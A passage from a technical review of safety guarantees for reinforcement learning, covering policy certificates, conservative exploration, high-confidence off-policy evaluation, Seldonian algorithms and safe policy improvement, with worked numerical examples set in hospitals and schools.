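An algorithm can also collect the data for a guarantee itself while it learns. In a hospital, the policy would then change after every patient. Because the algorithm keeps experimenting, it can use good policies for a hundred patients and then a much worse one for the next.

In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed that the algorithm output each policy before using it, with guaranteed bounds on how well the policy will perform. A doctor who finds the bounds too low can then intervene before the patient is treated.

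### What regret and PAC bounds leave open

Theorists had already proved many guarantees for learning algorithms, but these covered long runs of episodes. They are based on the optimality gap, the difference between the best possible expected return and the expected return of the policy used in an episode. Regret is the sum of these gaps over all episodes so far, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that sum. A PAC bound (for "probably approximately correct") limits the number of episodes whose gap exceeds a tolerance ε. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.05.

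Suppose a regret bound guarantees a total loss of at most 100 over 10,000 patients, with rewards between 0 and 1. Every patient could lose 0.01, or 200 patients could lose 0.5 each and the rest nothing. A PAC bound might also guarantee that at most 200 patients lose more than 0.1, but the hospital still can't tell whether the next patient will be one of them.

Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill introduced uniform-PAC, a stronger version of the PAC guarantee, in *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017). It holds for every error tolerance at once and also implies a regret bound. But Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that even a uniform-PAC algorithm can use a very bad policy in some late episode.

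### Guarantees that have to shrink

Dann and colleagues define two certificates that the algorithm issues before every episode. The return certificate is a range that contains the policy's expected return. The optimality certificate is a number at least as large as the policy's optimality gap.

An algorithm satisfies an IPOC bound (for "individual policy certificates") if it meets two conditions with probability at least 1 − δ:

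- All its certificates are correct, in every episode.
- Its optimality certificates shrink. Either their sum over the first T episodes stays below a stated limit (the cumulative version), or the number of certificates larger than ε stays below a stated limit for every ε (the mistake version).

The first condition would be worthless by itself, because an algorithm could meet it by reporting before every patient that the expected reward lies between 0 and 1, which is always true. The second condition rules this out. It also limits the return certificates, because the definition doesn't allow them to be wider than the optimality certificates.

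The second condition also forces the algorithm to learn. A certificate is never smaller than the true gap, so limiting the certificates also limits the gaps. The mistake version therefore implies a uniform-PAC bound and a regret bound. The certificates also show when learning has succeeded, so if all patients are alike, the hospital can stop the trial once a certificate falls below its tolerance and keep that policy.

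### Two treatments in numbers

In an invented trial with rewards between 0 and 1, doctors have given treatment A to 100 patients and treatment B to 25. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent interval for each treatment's true mean, the average plus or minus √(ln 40 / 2n), where n is the number of patients:

| Treatment | Patients | Average reward | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
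| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| B | 25 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Many learning algorithms follow a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means choosing the action with the highest upper bound. Here that is B, although A has the better average. Choosing B either gives a result as good as its upper bound or produces data that will lower the bound.

The return certificate for the next patient is the range for B, 0.23 to 0.77. The optimality certificate is 0.54 (0.77 − 0.23), because neither treatment's expected reward is above 0.77 and B's is at least 0.23. A clinician who requires a guaranteed expected reward of at least 0.4 would give A instead, because its lower bound is 0.46.

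These intervals are too narrow for a real trial. A 95 percent interval allows for one look at the data, but the learner computes a new one after every patient, and each look is another chance to be wrong. In a long enough trial, an interval would almost certainly miss the true mean at some point. Dann and colleagues therefore replace the Hoeffding term with

√( (0.52/n) × (1.4 ln ln n + ln(26SA(H + 1 + S)/δ)) )

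where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. This width is valid at all times at once. The term ln ln n covers the repeated looks, and it grows very slowly, from 1.5 at 100 observations to 2.6 at a million.

With this width and δ = 0.05, the range for A becomes 0.37 to 0.83 and the range for B 0.05 to 0.95, so the clinician would reject both treatments. (Some of the extra width covers estimates of transition probabilities, which this one-step example doesn't need.)

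### How ORLC handles several decisions

Dann and colleagues' main algorithm, ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates), extends this reasoning to episodes with several steps. Unlike the proofs from a known model, it starts without any transition probabilities. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It estimates the average reward and the transition probabilities for each state and action from all earlier episodes.
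2. Starting at the last step and working backwards, it computes two Q-values for each state and action. The optimistic one is the average reward, plus the expected optimistic value of the next state, plus a width for the uncertainty. The pessimistic one is the average reward, plus the expected pessimistic value of the next state, minus the width.
3. In each state, the policy takes the action with the highest optimistic Q-value. The two Q-values of that action become the state's optimistic and pessimistic values.
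4. The two values of the starting state are the ends of the return certificate, and the difference between them is the optimality certificate.

In the dosing problem, suppose the optimistic and pessimistic survival rates from the stable state are 0.98 and 0.90. In earlier episodes, the large dose stabilized 80 percent of patients with low pressure, and the width for this dose is 0.05. The optimistic value of the large dose is then 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.05 = 0.83, and the pessimistic value is 0.80 × 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.67. If ORLC chooses this dose, its optimality certificate is about 0.16. Uncertainty about the dose's effect contributes 0.10 of this, and uncertainty about what happens later contributes 0.06.

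The lower bound is harder to justify than the upper one. Standard statistical formulas apply to a quantity that was fixed before the data were collected, such as the value of the best policy. ORLC chooses a policy that looks good in the data, so that policy's estimated return is likely to be too high. A common solution allows for the largest plausible error in all the transition probabilities together, but this widens the interval by a factor of about √S.

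ORLC instead builds its lower bound around the value of the best policy, then subtracts an allowance for how far its own policy may fall short. It can compute this allowance because the shortfall is at most the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values. The same difference helps tighten the optimistic values, so the certificates also speed up learning. On random MDPs with 20 states and four actions, ORLC found the best policy faster than the algorithms that previously had the strongest regret and PAC bounds.

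### How many episodes it takes

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which ORLC issues a certificate larger than ε is at most of order

( SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε ) × ln(1/δ)

"Of order" omits constant factors and some logarithms. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the return is at most H. No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors, and ORLC was the first to reach it for PAC bounds. If the transition probabilities can change from one step to the next, the first term rises to SAH³/ε². *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lists this as the best possible rate for that case.

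In a small problem with 10 states, four actions, five steps and a tolerance ε of 0.5 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the first term is 4,000 and the second is 100,000. The optimal first term exceeds the second only when ε is below 1/(SH) = 0.02, where the two terms add up to more than five million. Even in this small problem, the second term alone corresponds to 100,000 similar patients, more than most hospitals will ever see.

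The hidden constants matter too. The width in the simpler version of ORLC includes the term 45SH² × φ², where φ is the width for repeated looks given above. In the same small problem with δ = 0.05, this term alone exceeds the largest possible return until the algorithm has tried an action in a given state more than 18,000 times, so until then the certificate for that action contains no information. A refined version in the paper's appendix reduces this number to a few hundred with the same theoretical guarantee.

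*Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to replace hidden constants in regret bounds with explicit ones for tasks without separate episodes. It proves a lower bound on regret with a constant that approaches 1/32 as the number of actions grows. It only partly proves the matching upper bound, so it gives no constant for that bound.

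An agent learns faster when taking one action also shows what some other actions would have done. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) proves an IPOC bound for such problems.

### Patients and students with different backgrounds

ORLC assumes that every episode involves the same MDP, but patients differ in age and medical history, and students differ in what they already know. Dann and colleagues' second algorithm, ORLC-SI (for "side information"), receives background features at the start of each episode. It assumes that the average rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features, and it estimates the weights by least squares.

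The width of a certificate depends on how many similar people the algorithm has seen. Suppose every patient has one of two traits, and 900 patients with the common trait and nine with the rare one have received a treatment. The certificate for the next patient with the rare trait is about √(900/9) = 10 times as wide as for the next patient with the common trait. A doctor can therefore leave familiar cases to the algorithm and take over the unusual ones.

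ORLC-SI satisfies only the cumulative version of the IPOC bound. The sum of its certificates grows in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the guaranteed average certificate halves when the number of episodes quadruples. But large certificates never stop appearing. Dann and colleagues prove this with an example in which two types of patient alternate and each type has a different best treatment. Each time a patient of the second type receives a treatment, the algorithm's formula slightly raises that treatment's upper bound for the first type. Eventually the bound is high enough that the algorithm tries the worse treatment on the first type again, and this keeps happening forever, though less and less often.

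A simulation tested ORLC-SI with 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and 10 background features. For the first two million episodes, four of the features were almost absent. They then became common, as if a clinic had started to receive a new group of patients, and both the optimality gap and the certificates jumped. Over all four million episodes, the certificates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true gaps, which the algorithm could not observe.

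Certificates can correlate highly with the true gaps and still be far from them. If certificates were always ten times too large, the correlation would be perfect. In a second simulation, with one decision per episode, the correlation was 0.88. But when a certificate exceeded 0.2, the true gap exceeded 0.2 in only about 42 percent of cases, so more than half of the alarms were false. Doctors who received that many false alarms might start to ignore all alarms.

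A simpler system could warn doctors about unfamiliar patients by checking their background features, but it would miss the drops in performance that happen when the algorithm experiments on familiar patients. In a test with 100 possible actions and no background features, ORLC's certificates also predicted drops of this kind.

### What happens when someone steps in

Steier recommends using a policy only when its certificate is below the desired tolerance, and collecting more data otherwise. But if the data come from the algorithm's own trials, each refusal to use the policy also prevents the algorithm from learning. Dann and colleagues let people decide whether to use the policy, but their limit on the number of large certificates assumes that the algorithm's policy runs every time.

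In the two-treatment example, the clinician rejects B and gives A. The learner gets one more result for A and none for B, so B's upper bound stays at 0.77. A's upper bound tends to fall towards its average of 0.60, and the learner proposes B again for every later patient. The certificates remain correct as long as the clinician doesn't use information missing from the data, but those for B never shrink. If the clinician had allowed B, nine more patients with an average of 0.50 would have brought its upper bound below A's, and the learner would have switched to A by itself.

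*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the clinician's veto with a rule. Its algorithm, StepMix, needs a baseline policy known to be acceptable and a minimum expected return. Before each episode, StepMix computes a pessimistic bound on the expected return of its optimistic policy. If the bound is below the minimum, it follows the baseline for only as many initial steps as it needs to meet the minimum, then switches to the optimistic policy. It can also mix two such policies at random to meet the minimum exactly. If even the baseline's bound is below the minimum, it uses the baseline and collects more data.

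With A as the baseline and a minimum of 0.4, this rule would give B to 27 percent of patients, since 0.27 × 0.23 + 0.73 × 0.46 is about 0.4. The learner would then keep learning about B, but the minimum holds only on average over the random draw. A patient who draws B is still guaranteed an expected reward of only 0.23, which a doctor may find hard to defend to that patient.

Li and colleagues also calculate what such caution costs. It adds regret of order

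H³SA × Δ₀ × (1/κ² + S/κ)

where Δ₀ is the baseline's optimality gap and κ is the margin between the baseline's expected return and the required minimum. This amount stays fixed however many episodes follow. If the baseline earns 0.60, raising the minimum from 0.4 to 0.5 halves κ, so 1/κ² rises from 25 to 100. In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix found the best policy without ever falling below the minimum, while a standard optimistic algorithm fell below it in early episodes.

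Liu and colleagues want to prevent any bad episodes late in learning. Their guarantee, called uniform last-iterate, limits the gap in every episode t to an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√t. They prove that common optimistic algorithms can't achieve this. Even one of the best can still choose an action with a gap of order t^(−1/4) in a late episode. Ignoring constants, that gap would be 0.1 after 10,000 episodes, while the guarantee would limit it to about 0.01.

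Algorithms that permanently discard an action once the data show it to be worse achieve the guarantee. But for MDPs, Liu and colleagues' method has to go through every possible policy, and even a small problem with 10 states, four actions and five steps has 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) policies. The guarantee also gives the first patients little protection, because the limit is still high when t is small.

### Averages and individual patients

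All these certificates concern the expected return. Suppose one treatment gives every patient a reward of 0.6, while another gives 60 percent of patients a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Both have an expected return of 0.6, so the same certificate could be correct for either.

Dann and colleagues suggest certifying other quantities in future, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. For the worst 10 percent, the CVaR is 0.6 for the first treatment and 0 for the second. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Dann, Tamkin and Brunskill, 2019) uses optimism to learn policies with a high CVaR. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) comes closer to a certificate, because one version of its algorithm computes both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate before each episode.

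*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) certifies a different measure of risk, an exponential utility, which can give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. Its method is for policies whose observations someone may have tampered with. The method runs a smoothed version of the policy many times on disturbed observations and computes a lower bound that holds with high probability. We still can't use a guarantee about the worst 10 percent of patients to predict whether the next patient will be among them.

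### Larger problems and neural policies

ORLC keeps separate counts for each state and action, so it only works for small problems, as does a table of Q-values. Larger problems require function approximation, which estimates values with a formula that covers similar states together. *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves the first uniform-PAC bounds for linear formulas, and *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) extends them to a broader class. These results limit the number of bad episodes but don't identify them in advance. Steier adds that current uniform-PAC results of this kind depend on a condition that people can rarely check in practice.

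For neural networks, researchers have turned to PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average performance of a distribution of networks, such as one network with small random changes to its weights. In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) applied it to policies for five simulated robots after training had ended. They ran each policy for 100 episodes, trained a second network to predict its return, and computed an upper bound on the prediction error. For well-trained policies, the bounds correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors on nearly all the robots. Tasdighi and colleagues wrote that certifying a policy while it learns would need a separate research program.

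Later that year, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, presented an algorithm that does this, PB-SAC. Every 20,000 steps, it computes a lower bound on the expected return and adjusts the policy to raise that bound. The bound is the average return in recorded episodes minus

√( R²(1 − γ²ᴴ) / (T(1 − γ²)) × τ × (D + ln(√2/δ)) )

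Here R is the largest reward per step, γ the discount factor and T the number of recorded episodes. D measures how far the distribution of networks has moved from a reference distribution. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the state no longer depends on where the episode began. τ appears because successive states in an episode resemble one another, so they contain less information than independent observations would.

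On four simulated robots, PB-SAC earned about as much reward as the ordinary version of the same learning algorithm. On the half-cheetah, its lower bound became informative within 100,000 steps and then rose with the policy's performance. PB-SAC doesn't certify how close a policy is to optimal, so a user can't tell how much better another policy might be.

The bound also depends on τ, which is unknown, so PB-SAC estimates it from how long successive rewards stay correlated. An estimate 100 times too high makes the deduction ten times too large and the certificate looser than necessary, but an estimate that is too low can make the certificate false. Zitouni and colleagues list this as a limitation. The theorem covers one batch of recorded episodes at a time, while an IPOC bound covers all episodes at once. With a new bound every 20,000 steps, the chance that at least one is wrong can exceed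 δ.

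## Guarantees computed from past records

An algorithm that certifies its policies while it learns has to try them on people, which hospitals and schools often can't allow. *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) gives the examples of a treatment plan and a personalized curriculum, where a bad policy may harm the people it is tested on. Off-policy evaluation instead uses records of what doctors or teachers did to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

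### Making each record stand for several patients

Suppose doctors gave a large dose to 20 of 100 patients, chosen at random, and 16 of the 20 survived. A new policy would give everyone the large dose. Each of the 20 represents five patients, so the policy's estimated survival rate is 16 × 5 / 100 = 0.80.

The same idea works for longer episodes. The probability of a whole episode is a product. At each step, it includes the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action and the probability that the patient then moves to the recorded next state. Dividing the episode's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy cancels the patient's part, because patients respond to a given dose in the same way whoever chose it. Only the action probabilities remain:

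w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s, and T is the number of steps. The estimated return of the new policy is the average of w × R over all n recorded episodes, where R is an episode's return:

estimate = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ

This method, called importance sampling, needs no model of how the drug works. Its estimate is right on average if the doctors' probabilities are known and the doctors sometimes took every action the new policy would take.

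The estimate can still be far off in any one set of records. Suppose the new policy prescribes one action at each of five steps, and doctors chose that action with probability 0.2 each time. The chance that a patient's treatment matched the whole plan is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, so a set of 10,000 patients would contain about three matches. The estimate gives each match a weight of 3,125 and everyone else a weight of zero. The estimated survival rate is therefore 0.63 if two matching patients survived, and an impossible 1.25 if four did. There is also a 4 percent chance that nobody matched, in which case the estimate is zero. Recording one matching patient's death as a survival raises the estimate by 0.31. With ten steps, only about one patient in ten million would match.

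### From an estimate to a lower bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound on the true return by subtracting b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the estimate, where b is the largest possible value of w × R and δ is the allowed chance of error. In the five-step example, b is 3,125. With 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 38, while the highest possible survival rate is 1. The hospital would need about 1.5 billion patients to reduce the deduction to 0.1.

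Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, reduce this problem by clipping. They replace every weighted return above a threshold c with c. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a valid lower bound on the true return. The bound is

average of clipped returns − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

where V is the variance of the clipped returns. A high threshold makes the second term large, while a low one discards too much of the return. They choose c using a twentieth of the records and compute the bound from the rest, because the proof requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the data it is applied to.

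They tested the bound on 100,000 episodes of the mountain-car task, each at most 20 steps long. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. The average was 0.191, and the 95 percent lower bounds were:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein, which uses the observed variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
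| Clipping | 0.154 |

Clipping doesn't help when almost no records match. With three matching patients in 10,000, the clipped average is at most 0.0003c, while the second term alone subtracts about 0.0009c, so the bound is below zero whatever the threshold.

In a second test, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator based on data from a large company's website, where the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement. The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. The researchers needed two million recorded visitors to get a lower bound of 0.077 on the new policy's click rate, just above the existing policy's rate. With five million, the bound was 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect two million records in a week or two, but a hospital could not.

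### Deploying only if the bound is high enough

A hospital can turn the bound into a rule: adopt a new policy only if its lower bound exceeds the performance of current practice. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, build an algorithm around this rule:

1. Set aside four fifths of the records for a final test.
2. Search the remaining fifth for the policy that should perform best among those likely to pass the test.
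3. Compute that policy's lower bound from the records set aside.
4. Return the policy if the bound reaches the required minimum. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The experiments compared the clipped bound with two approximate ones. The t-test assumes that the average weighted return follows a bell curve. The bootstrap draws thousands of new samples from the records and measures how much the average varies between them. On mountain car, the algorithm needed about 900 episodes to find an improvement with the clipped bound, while a version that improves its policy repeatedly needed as few as 50 with the bootstrap. The algorithms wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 percent of mountain-car trials and in none of the trials on two other tasks, below the allowed error rate of 5 percent.

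The 5 percent limit on the chance of approving a bad policy applies to one round of testing. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* gave the limit for k rounds as 2δ, where δ is the limit for one round. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. A hospital that tests a new policy every month at the 5 percent level could therefore have up to a 60 percent chance of approving at least one bad policy within a year.

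Thomas et al. (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, extended the rule from returns to any undesirable behavior that a user can define. They call such methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user specifies what must not happen and an acceptable chance of failure, and the designer must provide an algorithm that respects both. In an insulin-pump example from UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a medical researcher marks the past blood-sugar curves that fell dangerously low. The algorithm then changes the pump's settings only if it can show with high probability that such lows won't become more frequent. The researcher must recognize a bad outcome but needn't know which settings cause it. The group wasn't ready to test the algorithm on people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to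 avoid specific misbehaviors*.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) later applied the same split, search and safety test to training language models.

### Changing practice only where records are plentiful

The rule above accepts or rejects a whole policy. Safe policy improvement can instead keep current practice in some situations and change it in others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced the best-known method, SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in each state. If an action's count is below a threshold, the new policy must choose it as often as the doctors did in that state. Among the other actions, the policy can choose whichever looks best.

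*More for Less* (2023) gives the threshold that SPIBB needs for its guarantee:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)

V is the largest possible value, ζ the loss that the user will tolerate, γ the discount factor, and S and A the numbers of states and actions. With 10 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.8, δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.1 million records for each action in each state. Users therefore usually choose a much lower threshold by hand, which leaves them without a useful guarantee.

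Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found that the guarantees of several such methods become useful only with huge amounts of data. They also showed that Soft-SPIBB, a more flexible variant, is not provably safe, although its inventors had claimed it was. They modified the algorithm so that it could be proved safe, but the version that performed best in their experiments was a heuristic.

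More recent work aims to reduce the number of records needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relationships between transition probabilities, so that records from one state also help estimate the probabilities for another. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the standard guarantee's data requirement as substantial.

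*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) selects whole episodes in which nothing unsafe happened and trains a policy to copy them. A statistical test on a random sample of episodes limits the share of unsafe ones in the selection. This method avoids the weights used in reweighting, which grow with the length of the episode, and only requires some completely safe episodes. These made up 9 to 52 percent of the data in the benchmarks. In a hospital where every treatment carries some risk, an episode can end well by luck, and copying it may not repeat the result.

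### Intervals that rest on other assumptions

Importance sampling requires the probability of each choice a doctor made, which hospitals rarely know. Most readable trees and programs always choose the same action in a given situation, and for such policies importance sampling gives zero weight to any episode in which the doctor departed from the policy even once. Other methods avoid one or both problems by assuming more about the environment.

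*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) draws 2,000 new samples from the recorded episodes, fits a model of the environment to each, and simulates the new policy in every model. The lower bound is the return that 95 percent of the models exceed. The method doesn't require knowing the probability that the doctors would choose each action, but if no model of the chosen type can represent the environment, more data won't correct the error. In a test with the wrong type of model, the bound settled too low, but it could just as well have been too high, which is more dangerous. A second version combines a model with importance weights, so its estimate approaches the true value even if the model is wrong, but it does require the doctors' probabilities.

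*CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) weights single steps instead of whole episodes, so the weights no longer multiply over the length of the episode. If a combination of state and dose accounts for 2 percent of the steps in the records and would account for 6 percent under the new policy, each such step counts three times. However, the algorithm has to estimate these ratios, and its proof assumes that the recorded steps are independent, which successive measurements of one patient clearly aren't.

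In *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020) consider every Q-function in a chosen class that fits the records about as well as the true one should. The lowest and highest returns given by these functions are the ends of the interval. A smaller class gives a narrower interval but is more likely to leave out the true Q-function, in which case the guarantee fails. According to Wang and colleagues, the interval's width shrinks with the fourth root of the number of records, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

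| Method | Needs doctors' probabilities | Main assumption | Results in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped importance sampling | Yes | Independent episodes | No errors in 100,000 trials on artificial skewed data |
| Bootstrapped models | No | The model type can represent the environment | Errors near or below the allowed 5%, but more with only two episodes |
| CoinDICE | No | Independent steps and accurately estimated ratios | Close to the intended coverage over 200 trials per setting on simple tasks, less accurate on a robot arm |
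| Kernel Bellman bounds | No | The class contains the true Q-function | Average bounds over 50 trials enclosed the true return on two control tasks |

Clipped importance sampling never failed in its test because it is so cautious, but that caution also makes its bound lower. The CoinDICE result on the robot arm is weaker evidence than the others because Dai and colleagues checked whether the intervals contained the median estimate of many neural networks trained on the same kind of data, not the arm's actual return.

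### Missing actions, new patients and repeated tests

Past records contain no evidence of what happens after an action that doctors never took. Importance sampling counts the missing episodes as zero. If returns are never negative, the estimate is then too low, and a lower bound on the policy's return remains valid. But the same calculation underestimates harm. If doctors never gave a dose that causes dangerous lows in blood sugar, the estimated frequency of lows omits those the dose would cause, and the true frequency can exceed the computed upper limit. The user can avoid this by scoring the absence of harm as a reward, so that missing episodes lower the policy's estimated return. A learned model instead extrapolates to the missing episodes, which may be wrong. Steier recommends measuring how well the records cover the situations that the new policy would create, and not deploying it where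 coverage is poor.

A guarantee can also fail when the patients change. Suppose a policy saves 90 percent of younger patients and 60 percent of older ones. In records where 80 percent of patients are young, it saves 84 percent, but on a ward where only 30 percent are young, it saves 69 percent. Wang and colleagues compute the worst return over all environments within a set distance of the recorded one. Someone has to choose that distance by judging how different the new environment might be, and a larger distance lowers the bound. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists further methods for environments that change over time and for corrupted records.

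Testing many policies on the same records and choosing the best one raises the chance of approving a policy that is worse than current practice. If 20 policies are all worse than current practice and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Analysts can avoid this mistake by setting records aside for a single final test, as long as nobody reuses those records after a failure.

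### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Doctors often choose a treatment because of something that isn't in the records, such as how frail a patient looks. In an invented example, half of 1,000 patients are frail, but nobody recorded which ones. Doctors gave the large dose to 80 percent of the frail patients and 20 percent of the others:

| | Survival on the large dose | Survival on the small dose |
|---|---|---|
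| Frail patients | 60% | 50% |
| Other patients | 90% | 80% |
| All patients, according to the records | 66% | 74% |

The large dose is better for everyone, but it looks worse in the records because frail patients mostly received it. Overall, 70 percent of patients survived. Importance sampling estimates that 74 percent would survive if everyone received the small dose, but in reality only 65 percent would. More data would make the hospital more confident in the wrong estimate. With 100,000 such records, the 95 percent lower bound would be about 73 percent, above the current survival rate, so the hospital would adopt a policy under which more patients die.

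One solution is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes. Of the 1,000 patients, 500 received the small dose and 370 of them survived. If none of the other 500 would have survived on the small dose, the policy saves 37 percent, and if all of them would have, it saves 87 percent. This range contains the truth but is too wide to be useful. With five steps and a 0.2 probability that the recorded treatment matches the policy's at each step, the range would run from almost 0 to almost 100 percent.

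Sensitivity analysis narrows the range by assuming that the unrecorded reasons multiply or divide the odds of receiving a treatment by at most a factor Γ. The recorded probability of the small dose is 0.5. If Γ is 4, a patient's real probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so each patient who received the small dose stands for between 1.25 and 5 people instead of exactly two. To find the lower limit on the survival rate, the analyst gives survivors the smallest weight, 1.25, and lets those who died represent the rest. The 370 survivors then stand for 463 people, a survival rate of 46 percent. The upper limit is 84 percent. If Γ is 2, the range is 61 to 80.5 percent.

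The analyst can also calculate how large Γ must be to overturn the conclusion. Here, the lower limit falls below the current 70 percent once Γ exceeds about 1.3, so even a modest hidden influence could explain the apparent improvement. The analyst can't determine the true Γ, which is 4 in this example, from the records. Doctors who know the ward have to judge it, perhaps by comparing it with the influence of recorded factors.

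Longer episodes make the range much wider. If doctors chose the matching action with a recorded probability of 0.2 and Γ is 2, each step's weight lies between 3 and 9 instead of exactly 5. After five steps, a matching patient could represent between 243 and 59,049 people.

### How a small, readable class of policies helps

A small class leaves less room for a policy to look good by luck. If a hospital wants to test K policies on the same records with a 5 percent total chance of error, it can allow each policy a 5/K percent chance. In Hoeffding's inequality, this replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ), which grows slowly with K. Suppose each split in a decision tree compares one of ten measurements with one of ten thresholds, and each leaf assigns one of two doses. There are 400 trees with one split, and testing all of them makes the deduction only 1.7 times as large as testing one. For the 16 million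 trees with three splits in two layers, it is 2.6 times as large. For a neural network with a million 32-bit weights, the factor is about 2,700. Networks usually generalize better than this count suggests, but a guarantee that reflects this needs a different argument.

Holding back test records makes this correction unnecessary, but the search can still overfit the training records and produce a policy that fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore restrict the search to policies near the current one. If the current policy chooses an action with probability 0.4 and the search may move that probability up to halfway towards 0 or 1, the new probability must lie between 0.2 and 0.7. When cross-validation set the size of this restriction, the algorithm needed 400 episodes of mountain car to find an improvement instead of 900. Their policies weren't readable, so this is evidence for restricting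 the search in general. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) restricts the search further, to a fixed set of candidate policies.

A policy close to current practice also has more matching records. If doctors chose its action with probability 0.8 rather than 0.2 at each of five steps, about 3,300 of 10,000 patients followed the whole plan, and each counts about three times. The deduction in Hoeffding's inequality then falls from 38 to 0.04. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez apply a similar restriction to the reward. They accept only reward functions whose policies perform similarly to past behavior and can be evaluated with high confidence.

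Doctors can see where a readable policy departs from practice. If a tree follows the ward's usual rules except at one leaf, they can look up how many recorded patients reached that leaf and received the proposed dose. They can also ask colleagues why the others didn't receive it, and may learn of a reason that nobody wrote down. A readable policy can still be far from practice, since "always give the large dose" is readable and may match almost no records.

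## What has been tried in medicine and education

Medical researchers have built several readable policies and evaluated them in simulations or on past records. Education researchers have used learned policies to teach real students, but those policies were usually not readable.

### Treatment that never eases off as health worsens

The best policy for an MDP can give a sicker patient less treatment than a healthier one, which is contrary to what doctors expect. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues found this when they planned ten years of treatment for high blood pressure in *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*. In their model, the state includes whether a patient is healthy or has had a heart attack, a stroke or both. Each year the doctor chooses one of 196 drug combinations, from no drug to five standard doses. The reward counts quality-adjusted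 life years (QALYs), so a year in full health is worth 1 and a year with illness or side effects is worth less.

For a 45-year-old non-smoker with moderately raised blood pressure, the optimal policy in the final year prescribes one drug while the person is healthy and none after a heart attack or stroke. Few doctors would accept this plan. Garcia and colleagues think it arises because preventing a first event brings the largest gain in the model. After a first event, the extra benefit of a drug is usually smaller than the burden of taking it.

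A monotone policy rules it out. The researchers rank the health conditions from best to worst and the treatments from weakest to strongest, and require

π(s) ≤ π(s′) whenever s ≤ s′

where π(s) is the rank of the treatment given in condition s. For the 45-year-old, the best monotone policy prescribes the one drug in every condition.

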